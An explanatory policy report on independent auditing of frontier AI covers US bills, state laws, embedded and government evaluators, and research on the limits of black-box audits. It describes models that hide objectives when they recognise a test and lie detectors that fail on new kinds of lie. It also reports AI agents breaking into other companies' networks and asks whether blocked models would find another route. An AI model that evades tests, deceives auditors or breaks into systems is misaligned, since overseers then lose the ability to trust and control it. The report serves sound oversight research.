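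People harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO. They would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and an IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, few small organisations would accept a job that might expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But the bill removes most of the liability that helps keep financial auditors careful, and relies mainly on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

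### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also has an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues count this agreement among the evaluations that developers commission and pay for.

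An embedded evaluator can notice things that nobody thought to declare. An outside auditor can ask for a list of internal models, but someone who works in the building may hear about a model that is missing from it. An embedded evaluator can also keep asking follow-up questions.

Investigators working on a developer's premises may still lack such freedom. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's investigation as the only external one into the incident.

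Embedded evaluators depend on the company's goodwill, since it can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. They may also come to think like the staff they work with. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who found social and cultural ties between evaluators and developers' staff and warned of a "monoculture" in how both see AI risk. Boeing's authorised representatives also worked inside the company they were checking. METR's staff have a separate employer, which should help, but they still need Anthropic's permission to be there.

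A law could give embedded evaluators a right to stay and to report to a regulator. A coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) came close to asking for this in a September letter to Senate leaders. The groups argued that audits must be independent and compulsory because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

### Government testers

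Public employees have no client to please, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor may never see. In the United States, most of this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the centre currently exists because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it. A previous draft of the House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have given it a basis in law.

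Proposals differ on what should happen if government testers find something alarming. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework would let the government block a model that outside assessors consider unacceptably risky, but OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. An advisory tester can still be useful, but mainly if it publishes its warnings, because a developer would then find it hard to explain why it ignored one.

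Government testers are independent of the companies but may not be independent of politicians. In August 2026 the White House told a handful of technology companies about its process for reviewing models before release, but it had not published the details by September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the details. In November, the press reported that US testing staff were answering to the White House.

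If those reports are right, outsiders should be more cautious about the testers' verdicts. An administration may want to show that American AI is safe and ahead of China's, or it may be in a dispute with a particular developer. In 2026 the US government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered it to cut off foreign customers. A clean result that suits the administration, or a damning one about a company it dislikes, may be true, but it is weak evidence if the testers would have come under pressure to produce it anyway.

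The usual protections are published methods, fixed terms of office and a duty to report to the legislature as well as the executive. America's inspectors general have such a duty, but it did not protect those President Trump dismissed in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would do little to protect the new office, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue or lift an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint in its title.

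### What the laws and bills require

Two US states have created official schemes for approving verifiers and a third requires audits, but none of them does both. The state entries in the table are based on Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Duty on developers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an audit every year from 2028 | Competent and financially independent auditors, whom no official body has to approve |
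| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | None | Organisations that the state's Government Operations Agency designates |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | None, but companies may volunteer | Up to five organisations in a state pilot |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | House bill | An audit every year | A third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | House bill | The same audit, plus continuing assessment with a report at least every six months | An IVO with a federal licence |
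| Senate proposal | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Proof of reasonable precautions if the Commerce Secretary asks | Government auditors |

An Illinois developer will have to hire an auditor but will get little official help in judging which auditors are good. California will designate good auditors from 2028 but cannot require anyone to hire them. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an organisation that California has designated, though nothing seems to oblige it to. California has also passed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

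Companies that pass verification in Connecticut's pilot can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them. That gives them a reason to volunteer, but a careless verification could count against a person with a genuine injury. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether independent verification organizations would be useful.

The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The IVO that checks the largest developers under the Act must also judge whether the framework is good enough.

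The bill is less clear about whether the government may read the full annual audit. One passage gives the government a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would have to settle which applies, because an official who sees only the redacted copy cannot judge whether the redactions were fair.

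The House and Senate have been working on different designs. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), senators were discussing a general duty to take reasonable care, enforced by the Commerce Secretary, who could send government auditors to test products. Semafor reported in September that the negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not released their text. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a third plan in October that combines government testing with independent audits before release.

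The proposals also differ on how much states could regulate AI themselves. The House bill would stop states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers. Part of the Senate negotiators' draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The campaign groups that wrote to Senate leaders want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

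No version seems close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed the House bill still in committee in September, and Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals on November 25. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI package. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate.

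Even if the FRONTIER Act became law at the start of 2027, the licensing rules would not be due until the end of June. If the first licence followed six months later, the largest developers would have until about the end of 2028 to hire an IVO.

### Why querying a model is not enough

An auditor with black-box access can only send questions to a model and read its answers. This is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, because one clear demonstration proves it. It is much less useful for showing that a model cannot or would not do something, because the auditor may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

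Many claims also concern things outside the model. An auditor cannot learn from a model's answers whether the company kept a log, switched off a filter in April or trained another model it has not mentioned.

Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data succeeded, but a team that could only query the model did not.

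Developers resist deeper access because it exposes trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked whether an auditor with less access could compensate with more data or more computing power. They built small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors and gave them three tasks. For each task, they varied how deep the probe's access to the model was, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

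One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different degrees of bias to sort cases into two categories. More queries reduced the probe's error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Bias is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers contain most of what the auditor needs.

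In another task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. The researchers measured how often the probe rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine answer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score and internal calculations raised the average to about 0.69.

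The last task, scored the same way, was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one layer of internal calculations, the one nearest the output, improved the score by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with that layer and 100 example conversations, 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but without the layer, and 0.98 with the layer and 3,000 conversations.

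These results suggest that a law should base an auditor's access on the question the auditor has to answer. A developer that refuses to open up its model could reasonably offer more queries instead to an auditor checking for bias, but extra queries would be useless to an auditor who suspects that the developer is faking the answers.

The lie detectors were much worse at kinds of lie they had not seen in training. The average score of the detectors with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data sometimes made detectors worse at new kinds of lie, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of one type. Unlike a real auditor, the researchers also knew which replies were lies, because they had used a dataset in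 which the models lied on instruction.

The study did not test documents, logs or interviews, which may matter more than a model's internal calculations for finding out what a company did.

### Can behavioural tests support the claims that laws now require?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments have begun to demand evidence of things no behavioural test can establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever it recognises a test gets the same results as a model without that objective, much as Volkswagen's diesels passed emissions tests as if they were clean. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and found that many rely on behavioural tests for this evidence.

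Their logic is sound if the hiding always works, but a test still has some value if the hiding sometimes fails. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that every model without one passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective passes half the time, a pass lowers the overseer's estimate to about 5%. If such a model passes 95% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. Auditors can therefore make behavioural tests more useful by making them harder to recognise, for example by using records of real work.

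Examining a model's internals is not yet a complete alternative. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which a simple probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But Goyal and colleagues built detectors that also did very well until they were tested on a new kind of lie. An auditor cannot be sure that a model's real deception would resemble the examples used to train the probe.

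The best reply is probably that laws can require less than proof. Many of them require a developer to document its risks and precautions, which an auditor can verify. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, and that current methods for examining the inside of a model could not replace those tests. Their argument is strongest against an auditor who states that a model has no hidden objectives. It has less force if the auditor reports only that none were found, using tests that the model may have recognised, because the tests can support that claim.

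### Payment and scarce expertise

All the private designs risk repeating the problem that researchers found in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and long waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. They also want the auditors' work inspected by a body like the one that inspects American accounting firms. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate administrator run a fund to pay the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act requires regulations on conflicts of interest but lets the developer pick its own IVO.

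There may also be too few qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. A ban on hiring anyone who had recently worked for a developer would make auditors more independent but exclude many people who understand the technology.

The largest companies should be able to afford audits. A developer that spends $10 billion over three years spends about $3.3 billion a year, and two level 2 audits a year, at $1 million each, would cost about 0.06% of that. The difficulty is that developers can also afford to hire away the best evaluators.

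### Secrets, standards and false reassurance

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or help attackers. Other industries manage this risk with secure rooms, confidentiality agreements and teams that work separately. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer restrict its annual auditors' notes and require them to read material on site. Software can let an evaluator test a model without seeing the developer's secrets, but Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this only on small systems not in public use.

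Some evidence may be too sensitive even for confidential review. For research papers, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may then still describe their results, but may not use them to argue that a model is safe to release. The same rule would suit risk reports, because a company could keep its evidence secret but could not benefit from a claim that nobody can check.

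Critics also point out that auditors have few agreed methods to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for leaving CAISI to develop those methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure. It adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which incidents the law covers. Waiting for good standards is also a problem, because auditors learn what works partly by doing audits. Early verdicts should probably be narrow and expire on a set date.

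A certificate can do harm if people read more into it than the auditor found. Assurance levels would help, but only if companies had to state them whenever they mentioned the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would also let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to decide, so that a developer could not obtain a favourable verdict by withholding records.

### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

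Illinois and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophic risks, and the bill sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out most of the harm AI already does. An employer who uses a model to screen job applicants needs to know whether it treats them fairly, and an assessment of whether the model could help terrorists does not test that. The same model may need no outside check when it is used to draft emails.

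It would make sense to use separate verifiers for the gravest risks and for everyday harms, and to check everyday harms at the organisations that use the model. A verifier who has to check everything may check the gravest risks less carefully, especially while experts are scarce. The two jobs also need different people and different access. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that a bias auditor mainly needs many queries and enough computing power, which a developer can provide without revealing its secrets. Specialists in employment or medicine could do that work without taking evaluators away from studying cyberattacks.

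### One claim under each design

Anthropic claims that its public safeguards would have blocked its models' break-ins. Its evidence is its own tests, in which newer filters flagged all three transcripts it tried. An outsider would want to know whether the filters do flag those transcripts, whether the filters in use at the time would have flagged them, and whether a blocked model would have given up or found another way in.

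| Check | What it could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 audit by queries | Whether today's filters stop similar attacks that the auditor invents | Whether they would have stopped the original ones |
| Annual compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act | Whether the company followed its own rules on switching filters off for tests | Whether the rules were sensible |
| Level 2 audit or embedded evaluator | Which filters were in use on each date, and whether they flag the original transcripts | Whether somebody altered or withheld records |
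| Licensed IVO | The same, and whether the safeguards are adequate across the company, including in internal tests | Whether a stricter IVO would have agreed |
| Government testers | Whether the filters stop secret attack techniques that private auditors do not know | Whether politics affected the published verdict |
| Level 3 or 4 audit | Whether the records are genuine and complete, with much more confidence | Whether the filters would stop an entirely new kind of attack |

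Stopping three break-ins out of three is also weak evidence that the filter is reliable. A filter that stopped only half of such break-ins would stop all three one time in eight. An evaluator would need to see the filter block all of 59 varied attempts to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty.

Nothing blocked the model in the old transcripts, so rerunning them cannot show what it would have done after the filter blocked it. To find out, an evaluator would have to restart the model in the middle of each incident with the filters on, and let it keep trying in a copy of the victim's network where it could do no harm.
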